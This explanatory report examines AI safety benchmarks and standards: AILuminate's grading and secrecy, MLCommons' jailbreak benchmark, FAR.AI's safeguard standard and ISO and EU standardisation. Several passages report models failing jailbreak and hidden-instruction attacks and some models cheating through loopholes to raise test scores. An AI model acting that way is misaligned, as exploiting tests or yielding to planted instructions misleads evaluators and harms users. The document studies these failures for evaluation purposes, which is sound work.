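Because of grader errors, even a perfectly safe chatbot would just miss a Very Good. No system could reliably earn an Excellent unless the grader wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of safe answers. MLCommons' FAQ page, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, says that the test has enough prompts to limit the effect of mistaken verdicts. More prompts reduce the effect of chance, but a grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers will still do so at that rate.

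### Practice scores and hidden scores

Developers can run AILuminate in four ways. Three are for their own use, and only the fourth, the official test, produces a grade they may advertise.

| Test | Prompts | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 from the practice set | Llama Guard, an open safety filter from Meta |
| Offline practice | The whole practice set | Llama Guard or another open grader |
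| Online practice | About half of all the prompts | The secret official grader |
| Official | The hidden set | The secret official grader |

A chatbot trained on the practice prompts should do better on them than on the hidden ones. Suppose its violation rate is 0.8% on the practice set and 1.6% on the hidden set. With 12,000 prompts in each set, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.3 percentage points, so this gap of 0.8 points probably has another cause. For a single hazard, with 1,000 prompts in each set, the same gap could still be due to chance.

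The developer should compare the official score with the online practice score, because both come from the same grader. A gap between the official score and an offline one might only mean that Llama Guard is more lenient.

Similar scores on the two prompt sets are less informative than a gap between them. The same three suppliers provided both sets, so a developer that trained on thousands of imitations of the practice prompts would probably improve on both.

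MLCommons says it balanced the official and practice prompt sets so that a system should score similarly on both, but it gives no figures for how closely real systems' scores agree. It invites developers to get in touch if their official and practice grades differ significantly. Developers can't publish the gap because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish practice results. MLCommons could publish the gap for each system, or at least the average, without revealing any prompts.

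### Who makes the decisions

MLCommons is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for trade associations and similar business groups. Ghosh and colleagues say its board balances members from universities, small companies and large companies. Anyone could join the working group that wrote AILuminate, and the group made design decisions, such as which hazards to cover, by consensus. One of its three chairs worked at Google and the other two at universities. Contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions.

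Consensus prevents a large company from outvoting everyone else, but it favours people who can attend many meetings, and a company can pay staff to attend. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that there was no public comment period and that the rules follow American cultural norms. They don't say which participants wanted which definitions, so there is no evidence that companies asked for the lenient rule on disclaimers.

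Companies also helped pay for the benchmark, and sponsors could have their systems included in the first published results. MLCommons chose the other systems mainly by public interest, starting with those from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It added an older model from a nonprofit to show how hard the test was. Under a later policy, MLCommons notifies developers and offers them a practice test before it tests their systems.

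Some developers keep their systems out of the published rankings. The French results on MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* page list three systems that qualified but are not ranked: xAI's Grok-3 preview, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and a Nemotron model from NVIDIA. Their makers either prohibit benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. The AILuminate paper's first author works at NVIDIA, so helping to write the test evidently doesn't commit a company to publishing its results. MLCommons deserves credit for naming the missing systems, since readers might otherwise assume it had never considered them.

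MLCommons answers concerns about conflicts of interest by pointing to its open process, its outside prompt suppliers and its directors' legal duty to the organisation. It also says there is "little to no long-term incentive to 'cheat'" on the benchmark. This claim is hard to reconcile with letting companies advertise their grades, because developers have a reason to cheat, at least in the short term, if a better grade helps to sell their chatbots.

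MLCommons' membership is on public record. The group reports changes to the US Justice Department under a law that limits antitrust damages against registered joint research ventures, and the department publishes notices of those changes, such as one in the Federal Register (2025).

### What users may publish

A company that advertises an official AILuminate grade must state the system, the language, the benchmark's full name and version, and the date it looked up the result. It must also print a trademark notice. Ghosh and colleagues add that the advertised product must have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the one tested. A company that breaks the rules risks a public correction, restrictions on using the AILuminate name or a permanent ban from the benchmark.

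Some of the restrictions also affect researchers. MLCommons forbids publishing results even from the 1,200 demo prompts, although their Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and adapt them. Publishing a score from those prompts without using the AILuminate name would probably comply with the licence, but a cautious university lawyer might advise against it.

The guidelines also prohibit comparing AILuminate results with results from other benchmarks. This is sensible if it stops a company from presenting a Very Good on AILuminate as better than a rival's 90% on HarmBench. Read literally, though, the rule would also forbid research like the study by Ren and colleagues, which compared models' safety scores with their capability scores. A rule against misleading comparisons in advertisements would protect customers without discouraging such research.

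### What MLCommons withholds about jailbreaks

In October 2026, MLCommons published the results of a second benchmark, which measures how well models resist jailbreaks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They sent each request plainly and then in versions disguised by known attacks. The "resilience gap" is the difference between the rates of safe answers to the plain and disguised requests. On average, disguising the requests raised the rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

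The gap differed widely between models. The three smaller ones had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the overall figure is a simple average across the eight, the other five had a mean gap of about −0.5 points, meaning they did slightly better under attack. Three of the five had negative gaps. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including mistakes by the grader and models that didn't understand the disguised request.

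Publishing the attacks would help people who want to misuse the models. Anyone can download these models, so their developers can't fix every copy. Maple and colleagues therefore divided their material by the harm it could do.

| Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade and resilience gap | Each model's results by hazard or type of attack |
| Results by hazard and by type of attack, combined across models | The particular attacks, disguised prompts and code |
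| Scoring rules and the grader's error rates | The grader's component models, instructions and thresholds |

MLCommons treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow, not the most likely one. It expects never to publish individual models' results for weapons of mass destruction, because they could show an attacker which model to use. But it expects to publish individual models' results for child sexual exploitation later, because child-safety experts said these would help organisations that respond to this abuse.

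MLCommons has also decided to publish a model's results for a single hazard only if it can give a margin of error. This release doesn't meet that condition because the grader makes more mistakes than MLCommons wants, and 24 requests per hazard are too few for precise results. Even a model that answered all 24 plain requests safely could have a true failure rate of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence. Disguising these requests in several ways produces more answers but doesn't add any new underlying requests.

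This policy gives more information about the grader than AILuminate's original paper did, because it includes measured error rates. The outside review is weaker. Maple and colleagues say that authorised auditors and researchers can examine the withheld evidence, but the only such review they mention is a member organisation's review of the attacks. A member has more access and expertise than most outsiders, but it is checking the work of its own group.

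MLCommons shared preliminary results with working group members and outside experts before publication. The paper's authors include staff from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, which all make models. Consulting them probably improved the policy, but it also gave companies with a commercial interest a say in what the public learned. MLCommons concealed the names of the tested models in an earlier draft of the benchmark, in line with its policy for unfinished benchmarks.

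### NVIDIA's free suite

NVIDIA took a more open approach with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for finding and reducing risks in AI models. It released the tools on GitHub on 1 December 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Other contributors include Cisco, Scale AI and Hugging Face, which NVIDIA has agreed to buy. They belong to an industry coalition that NVIDIA introduced in July 2026 and that moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit, two months later. Anyone can read the code, but companies should check the licence before building it into a product.

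NVIDIA and Microsoft wrote the Enterprise Model Risk Management Taxonomy, the list of risks the suite is based on. The testing company Artificial Analysis has built this taxonomy into its Safety Index, a public ranking of open-weight and commercial models. The index also includes legitimate requests, so a model can't do well by refusing everything, as it could on AILuminate.

NVIDIA and Microsoft both release models that could appear in such a ranking, and they decided which risks it covers. They may have chosen well, and large companies know a lot about what goes wrong with AI at work. But a list written for businesses might emphasise leaks of customer data more than a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager's delusions. Critics can propose a different list, but Artificial Analysis doesn't have to adopt it.

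NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the suite, because giving it away could bring customers to its other products. Developers can use the suite to find a model's weaknesses, train the model further and test it again. IT之家's *助力 AI 管控* reports that they can then deploy the model through NVIDIA's NIM service. This commercial interest is a reason to look carefully at what the suite measures, but it doesn't mean the measurements are wrong.

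### Gray Swan's free scores

Gray Swan releases the scores in its Frontier Hazard Tracker under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, but not the prompts. It has close ties to companies that it ranks, including NVIDIA, its partner on most of the tracker's benchmarks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance among the laboratories that use Gray Swan's services. Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan also sells a program that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses and another that blocks harmful answers, so it benefits when companies worry about the failures it measures.

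The first results don't show an obvious bias towards customers or partners. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, 0.8% of the time, on a test of whether models exploit loopholes to get a good score. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, though both companies are also customers. An NVIDIA model did worst on a test of hidden instructions. Attackers compromised it 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

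A company that wanted to flatter its partner would be unlikely to publish that figure. The results are weaker evidence about subtler bias, such as choosing scenarios that happen to suit one developer's training.

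## How do formal standards compare with free metrics?

Gray Swan and MLCommons make the rules for their own tests. A formal standard is a specification that a recognised standards body adopts through a fixed procedure, usually after a vote by national representatives. The best-known body, ISO, publishes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A formal standard can gain legal effect, which a free benchmark rarely has, but it takes longer to write and often costs money to read. The main AI standards also describe how to manage or test a system but don't score it.

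### How a standard is made

A standard begins as a proposal, and its backers must show a need for it, such as market demand, according to AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*. At ISO, a working group of experts then writes a draft and revises it until the committee in charge of the subject agrees on the text. ISO's full members, one per country, vote on that draft. ISO then publishes the standard, sometimes after a second vote.

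The main ballot lasts three months, and ISO expects its members to circulate the draft widely in their own countries for comment. AILuminate had no such comment period. An ISO draft passes if at least two-thirds of the countries that participate in the committee vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Suppose 40 participating countries and 10 others vote. If 28 of the 40 and nine of the 10 vote yes and the rest vote no, the draft meets the first condition but fails the second, because 13 of 50 votes is 26%. A draft can therefore fail with 74% support, so the drafters have a good reason to settle objections early, perhaps by making the text vaguer.

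Companies have no vote at ISO. Their employees can still join the working groups and the national committees that decide how each country votes.

*Opplæringstrinn II*, training material from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, gives a timetable of up to 36 months from proposal to publication. The shortest route, on which a finished draft goes straight to the main ballot, can take nine months.

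ISO reviews each international standard at least every five years after publication. As of June 2026, its list of AI projects includes one revision that directly concerns metrics. The existing document covers the performance of classifiers, which are programs that sort things into categories. Its replacement will add three other kinds of task, including recommendation. A safety grader is a classifier that sorts answers into safe and unsafe. Evaluators could therefore use the document to report how often their grader errs, but the document doesn't define which answers count as harmful.

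### Managing, testing and scoring

ISO's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, applies to organisations rather than models. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation develops or uses AI responsibly (ISO, 2023). The organisation plans its controls, applies them, checks the results and corrects any problems. An auditor can then certify that it does these things.

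ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum rate of unsafe answers, so two certified companies can sell chatbots that differ greatly in safety. One might allow unsafe answers to at most 1% of test prompts, while the other allows 10%. Both can pass the audit if each measures the rate, records it and acts when it exceeds its own limit. A public benchmark such as HELM Safety would show the difference between the chatbots. But a hospital couldn't learn from a benchmark score whether the developer investigates complaints or has anyone responsible for fixing the chatbot, which an audit should check.

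A separate series, ISO/IEC 42119, deals with testing AI systems. By June 2026 ISO had published only one part of it.

| Part | Subject | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Draft near final approval |
| 7 | Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) | Early drafting |
| 8 | Quality of systems that answer text prompts with text | Early drafting |

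ISO's list did not include Parts 1, 4, 5 or 6. ISO (2025) describes Part 2 as guidance on applying to AI an older series about software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119. Testers identify a system's risks first and then choose methods to suit them. Readers also need the older series, which ISO sells separately.

Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119 will probably come closest to a safety benchmark. According to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, from the British standards body BSI, it will cover how to assess the quality, including the safety, of chatbots and similar systems, and how to interpret and document the results. It will build on Part 7 and on a standard for evaluating language systems, neither of which ISO had finished by June 2026.

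The scope of Part 7 includes definitions, the choice of objectives and attacks, and methods for planning and running an assessment. The project has moved slowly. Serbia's standards body dates its current stage to 15 April 2025 (ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*), and sixteen months later the German body still listed it as an approved project without a committee draft (DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*).

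Judging by the scopes of Parts 2, 7 and 8, the series will cover how to plan a test and interpret the results, but it won't supply prompts or a pass mark. This is probably wise. HarmBench, for example, is already saturated. If a committee had chosen HarmBench's 400 requests at the start of a three-year process, the standard could have been out of date by the time ISO published it. A standard for designing benchmarks should last longer, and others can keep replacing the test content.

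### Four bodies compared

Europe has three recognised standards bodies. CEN covers most subjects, CENELEC covers electrical engineering, and ETSI covers telecommunications. Unlike all of these bodies, NIST has no voting members, but the table includes it because companies and officials use its guidance much as they use formal standards.

| | ISO/IEC | CEN-CENELEC | ETSI | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
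| Access | Mostly for buyers | Mostly for buyers, with free reading of some standards that support EU law | Free online | Free online |
| Price | 225 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001 | National bodies set prices | None | None |
| Authorship | Experts from national bodies | Experts from European national bodies | Experts from member organisations, including companies | NIST staff, often after public comment |
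| Voting | One vote per country | National votes, with more weight for large countries | Members decide, with national votes on European Standards | None |
| Speed | 9 to 36 months on paper | About six years on average for a European standard | The same average for European Standards, less for simpler documents | NIST sets its own timetable |

The speeds in the table are only roughly comparable, because ISO's figures come from a planned schedule, while the six years is the European Commission's average for finished standards. Adoption by other standards bodies adds further delay. ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and Slovenia published its edition of the European version in May 2026 (SIST (2026)).

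ISO charges 225 Swiss francs for the 51 pages of ISO/IEC 42001 and 159 francs for the 34 pages of the testing overview. Both work out to between four and five francs a page. National bodies sell their own editions, such as a draft of ISO/IEC 42001 in German and English that DIN (2025) offers from €161.20.

These prices matter mainly to people such as students and journalists who want to know what a company's certificate means. Even after paying, they still need permission to reprint more than short extracts. By contrast, anyone in the United States can copy NIST's staff-written guidance into a textbook or a rival checklist.

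### Paying to read rules with legal force

The dispute over prices is sharpest when a law relies on a standard. In the EU, the Commission can ask the European standards bodies to write a harmonised standard to support a law. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but these are usually harder.

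Public.Resource.Org, a US nonprofit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice reversed that ruling on 5 March 2024 in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (C-588/21 P).

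The judges found an overriding public interest in disclosure, according to the Court's press release, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced. They reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the rule of law requires free access to the law. They added that people may need to read a standard to check whether a product complies.

The Court did not decide whether the standards had copyright. Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reports that CEN and CENELEC stressed after the ruling that copyright still applied and could limit what readers do with a released document. The ruling therefore gave people a right to see these standards, but not to reuse or change them.

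Even seeing formal standards takes some effort. In its decision on one request, the European Commission (2025) directed the applicant to a page that requires an EU account. The applicant had complained in July 2024 that the Commission had missed its legal deadline, and did not get a first answer until November. The Commission held only the cover and foreword in English for one of the standards, which covers environmental labels.

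A US court reached a similar result under copyright law. Three standards organisations, including ASTM, sued Public.Resource.Org for posting standards that government regulations refer to. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit held that posting such standards for non-commercial purposes is fair use. The ruling leaves the copyright in place and does not cover standards that no law has adopted. Other federal appeals courts don't have to follow it.

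### Do sales have to fund the work?

Standards bodies mainly argue that somebody has to pay for the process. *Is it really all about the money?*, a 2025 article on the European ruling, confirms that these bodies rely on sales to fund their work. IBF Solutions, which sells safety software to machine makers, warns that national bodies would lose income. It adds that European and international standards could diverge, because many European standards are copies of ISO standards, which ISO still charges for.

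The experts who write a standard are usually paid by their employers, so sales mostly pay for the staff who organise the meetings, ballots and translations. That work is necessary, but ETSI and the body that sets the internet's technical standards fund it with money from participants and publish everything free online, according to CircleID's *Recent Advancements in the Rights to Public Knowledge*, a strongly worded opinion piece against paywalls. In the ASTM case, the judges noted that Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for 15 years and that the owners had produced no economic analysis showing harm to their sales.

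These examples show that a standards body can survive without selling its standards, but not that every existing body could easily switch. One drawback of relying on participants' money for AI safety standards is that AI developers would be funding the rules for their own products.

ISO and IEC also sued the European Commission in December 2024. In the notice of the action, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argue that the Commission should have consulted them before disclosing their standards. They also argue that it never assessed whether the public interest in disclosure extends to international standards, or whether disclosure would harm international relations. The case was apparently still pending in late 2026.

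Meanwhile, a dispute about cigarettes weakened part of their position. A Dutch foundation that works to prevent youth smoking had asked the authorities to check that filter cigarettes met EU emission limits. A public directive sets the limits but refers to ISO standards for the measurement method. On 21 April 2026, the Court of Justice ruled in Case C-155/24 that people must have free and effective access to such standards and that the EU must bear the cost, as IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'* explains.

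Clarke-Williams (2026), in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access*, wrote that ISO might have to make many of its standards free as a result of the ruling. CEN and CENELEC welcomed the ruling but read it more narrowly. In their view, it confirms that free access is compatible with copyright and that existing ways of providing access are enough.

In October 2026, the Commission proposed to write the access rules into legislation and create registers that help people find the standards, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026). The proposal would also cut the average time for making a European standard from about six years to four. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU must approve it before it takes effect.

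The cigarette ruling could matter for AI metrics. A limit on tar is meaningless to someone who doesn't know how the laboratory measures tar, as is a limit on unsafe answers to someone who doesn't know how they are counted. If an EU law required chatbots to pass a named safety benchmark, people affected by the law could argue that they must be able to read the method for free. A court might still let the benchmark's owner keep the prompts secret. No EU court has yet decided this for an AI test.

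### The first harmonised standard for the EU AI Act

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023. More than three years later, it cited the first one, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, in the EU's Official Journal, the step that gives a standard its legal effect. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, reported this on 2 December 2026. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, and a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity with that article.

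EN 18286 is more like ISO/IEC 42001 than a benchmark, since both standards cover how an organisation works. A company can gain the presumption of conformity without reporting what share of its system's answers are unsafe. The presumption does not extend to Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust. That article also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so the law leaves room for metrics that EN 18286 does not provide.

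The reasoning in the toy-safety case should let people read EN 18286 for free, because it is now a harmonised standard with legal effect. They would still see only the finished text, although knowing which companies asked for a lenient clause would help them judge it. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission in late November to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

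### STREAM, a free standard for reporting results

Anyone may write a document and call it a standard. Researchers have published several for AI free of charge, without national votes or legal force. One of them, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, sets out what a developer should disclose when it tests whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It covers benchmark tests but not experiments with human participants. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

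STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. At most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders.

| Group | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, and how well the grader agrees with people |
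| Elicitation (getting the model's best performance) | The exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on |
| Model's performance | The margin of error and the number of runs |
| Comparison with people | Who the human participants were and how they scored |
| Interpretation | What evidence would change the conclusion, and any notable disagreement about it |

With the grader's agreement rate and the number of questions, readers could begin to judge whether a small difference between two models means anything.

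McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave details that could help an attacker out of the report. Developers would instead show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then adds a statement to the report. Readers have to trust that body, but it has less reason than the developer to overlook a problem.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers separately rated each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three researchers then discussed the ratings and invited the companies to object before finalizing them.

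Together, the three reports satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, eight of them fully. No single test came close to that total. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for a test about laboratory procedures but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions about biological risk. None of the three reports gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or the conditions under which the developer would abandon its conclusion.

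Missing details can change what a result appears to show. OpenAI's o3 report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the newer model seemed no more capable. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio, the test's maker, later required both models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%, a real improvement in a potentially dangerous ability that readers of OpenAI's report would have missed. SecureBio published its recommended method only after that report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

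The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. On the virology test, the experts took a harder version than Gemini did, so that comparison favors the model. Even so, scoring about as well as experts is much more alarming than scoring somewhat better than the last Gemini model.

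The study covers three unusually detailed reports, so it can't show how the rest of the industry behaves. The companies wrote the reports before STREAM existed, so the ratings don't measure how well developers follow it. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that the ratings required judgement. The examples are more convincing than the totals because readers can check them against the reports.

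STREAM rates only the reporting, so a developer could describe a badly designed test perfectly and get full marks. It also has no means of enforcement. McCaslin and colleagues compare it to CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting medical trials. Many medical journals require authors to follow CONSORT, but AI developers publish their own model reports, so no editor can send one back.

### A minimum standard for safeguards

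In July 2026, FAR.AI published version 1.0 of its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a free standard that tests the model itself. It defines a set of attacks that the safeguards of any leading model should withstand. The set is limited to known types of attack that some developers already block, and leaves out more complex and expensive ones. Failing is therefore a serious warning, but passing doesn't prove that a model is secure.

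FAR.AI introduced the standard together with a ranking of four models. It ran 1,500 attacks against each model. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and experts guided the other 500. The harmful requests concerned weapons capable of mass harm, explosives and hacking. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in one field.

| Model | Universal attacks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
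|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

This is more useful to a buyer than a certificate for good management, because it shows a large difference between products on sale. The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's own software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. Even if none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. FAR.AI did not measure how much an answer would have helped a real attacker.

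Developers can prepare for these attacks because FAR.AI has published the standard. This is partly intended, since a model that resists known attacks is harder to misuse. A good result would still be only weak evidence that a model resists unpublished attacks, and FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as methods change.

ISO's document on red teaming was still at an early stage a month after FAR.AI released its standard. FAR.AI could move faster because it did not need agreement from dozens of countries, but this also meant that one organisation decided which attacks to include and where to set the threshold. It sent its findings to the developers for correction before publication, which is a much weaker check than a vote or an open comment period. A regulator that wanted to require the standard would have to justify those choices itself.

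### Guidance from the developers

AI companies also write this kind of guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes papers on how to evaluate advanced models, including a classification of methods for testing biological risks. McCaslin and colleagues refer readers to that classification and also cite the Forum on thresholds for dangerous abilities and the hazards of publishing too much.

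The Forum's advice is useful because its member companies know things that outsiders don't, such as how their models behave before safety training and which tests are practical in the weeks before a release. But the companies also share an interest in methods that are cheap and rarely delay a release, which could influence the tests they recommend. The Forum's papers are free, so outsiders can at least read them and propose stricter rules, as McCaslin and colleagues did with help from experts at the companies.

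Free documents of this kind may also enter European law. Prompt Media reports that the Commission's October 2026 proposal would make it easier to use technical specifications from outside the official system, on conditions set at EU level. In urgent cases or very specialised fields, other standards organisations could contribute to the technical work. A free reporting standard such as STREAM might be suitable, but it would first have to meet the EU's conditions.

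## Can a test be secret and still open to scrutiny?

Hiding a test's questions makes it harder for developers to train on them, but also deprives critics of what they need to check the test. As a compromise, Truong and colleagues propose hiding a benchmark's content but publishing its design. Other researchers want to publish the questions without the full answers, keep the questions secret only until the test is over, or test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets.

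### Hide the questions, publish the method

Truong and colleagues use the SAT, the American university entrance exam, as one of the examples they follow. Its owner, the College Board, keeps the live questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades for different groups of students. An equivalent study for a safety benchmark would have to show that models with better scores cause less harm in use, and data on harm is much harder to collect than students' grades.

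An AI test also needs stricter secrecy than the SAT, because a student forgets most of the questions but a developer can save every one it receives. Truong and colleagues therefore advise test owners to keep replacing hidden questions and to limit how often they use each one.

They would hide the answers and scoring thresholds too. Discussing Chatbot Arena, they argue that owners should also hide the rules for combining and reporting scores, because developers can tune their models to a rating formula they know. This much secrecy seems excessive for a safety test. If MLCommons hid the thresholds between AILuminate's grades, a buyer couldn't tell what "Good" meant. A developer gains little from knowing that the limit for the top grade is 0.1%, since the limit doesn't reveal which prompts to prepare for.

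Truong and colleagues also give the arguments for two more extreme positions. Supporters of full transparency say that any hidden part can conceal bias and favours people with privileged access. They would deal with contamination by constantly adding questions. The dispute over FrontierMath supports their worry about access, because OpenAI had most of the questions while its competitors had none. Supporters of full secrecy say that models can memorise almost anything they see, so an uncontaminated score matters more than letting others repeat the test. They could add that even publishing a description of the format helps a developer train a model on the test's style.

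Truong and colleagues reply that secrecy and openness can coexist if they apply to different parts of the test. But publishing the design doesn't reveal faulty questions like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Someone other than the owner eventually has to see the questions. That could be an independent auditor before the test, or everyone after the owner retires them.

### NIST's face recognition tests

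The US standards agency NIST has long combined secret test material with public reporting in its Face Recognition Vendor Test. Any company may submit an algorithm, which NIST tests on images the company has not seen. In the 2006 round, NIST tested every company's algorithm on the same data under the same conditions. NIST often keeps the images secret after a round ends.

NIST publishes the protocols and detailed results, including two standard error rates. The false match rate is how often a system takes two different people for the same person, and the false non-match rate is how often it fails to recognise that two images show the same person. NIST has separate tracks for comparing two faces, searching a database and recognising people in masks. Its reports also analyse how results differ between demographic groups. If a system wrongly matched 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers overall but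 1 in 1,000 pairs of elderly women, a police force could learn this from the report without seeing the test photographs.

Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST as high, partly because it has no product to sell. They rate the openness of its design as only "moderate", since outsiders can see little of the specific tasks. They say no benchmark they examined fully meets their ideal. NIST's tests are good evidence that governments and companies will rely on a secret test run by a neutral body, but their design is not fully public.

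Keeping a test secret is also easier for face recognition than for chatbots. The companies hand their algorithms to NIST, so the test images can stay there, whereas most developers of leading chatbots refuse to hand over their models. Readers can also interpret a face recognition error rate without seeing the images, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. A rate of unsafe answers depends on many borderline judgements about harm. To be equally clear, the owner of a safety test would have to publish more than NIST does, such as the grading rules, the grader's error rates and examples from retired questions.

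### Why uncertainty might spread a developer's effort

Secrecy may also influence what a developer works on. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates have to study all of a subject if they can't predict which part the exam will cover.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) modelled this idea in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. In their economic model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier for him, but his employer doesn't. The employer wants him to put effort into both. If the employer announces how much each task counts, the worker concentrates too much on the easier one. The employer can instead prepare two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and choose between them at random after the work is done.

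Suppose an AI developer has 100 days to divide between resisting attacks and protecting privacy. Each day adds 1.2 points to its attack score or 1 point to its privacy score. If the evaluator announces that it will average the two scores, the developer spends all 100 days on resisting attacks, which gives an average of 60 points, compared with 50 for working only on privacy. If the evaluator instead announces that a coin toss after the work is done will decide which score counts, working only on resisting attacks gives an even chance of 120 points or zero. A cautious developer would rather divide its time. If it values a result by the square root of the points, so that each extra point matters less than the last, its best plan is about 55 days on resisting attacks and 45 on privacy.

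A developer that doesn't mind risk would still spend every day on attacks, because its expected score would be 60, compared with 55 if it divided its time equally. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme is better if the worker isn't cautious enough, if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance. Even when hidden weights work, the worker wants higher pay for accepting the risk.

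Safety evaluators usually want balance, since a chatbot that resists attacks but leaks private data isn't safe. It is less clear that developers are risk-averse, as hidden weights require. A company that cares only about first place on a leaderboard may prefer to gamble. A company that can test 27 versions and publish only the best result, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, has little reason to fear a bad score on any one of them. Hidden weights should therefore work best when each model gets one attempt and a bad result has consequences.

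*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies a public rule that leaves the outcome partly to chance. In one of its examples, people have scores from 1 to 100, and those with at least 50 are qualified. Raising a score by one point takes effort equal to a third of the value of acceptance and doesn't make anyone more qualified. If the cut-off is 52, people with 50 or 51 raise their scores to reach it. Nobody with 49 does, because gaining three points would take as much effort as acceptance is worth. The rule accepts exactly the qualified people, but those who started at 50 or 51 have wasted their effort.

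Suppose the rule instead accepts people with 49 points a third of the time, people with 50 two-thirds of the time, and everyone above that. An extra point now raises the chance of acceptance by at most a third, so nobody gains by paying for one, but the rule makes some wrong decisions about people with 49 or 50.

Truong and colleagues cite this work in support of hidden tests, because a developer that faces a changing hidden set also gets a partly random score. But Braverman and Garg's model has only one score, so it shows that randomness can discourage wasteful gaming but doesn't show that it makes a developer spread its effort. The random rule is also unstable, because once nobody is gaming the test, the evaluator can make fewer mistakes by returning to a sharp cut-off. People therefore have to trust the evaluator not to do this. Braverman and Garg also consider secrecy impractical as a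 defence, because some information will leak over time.

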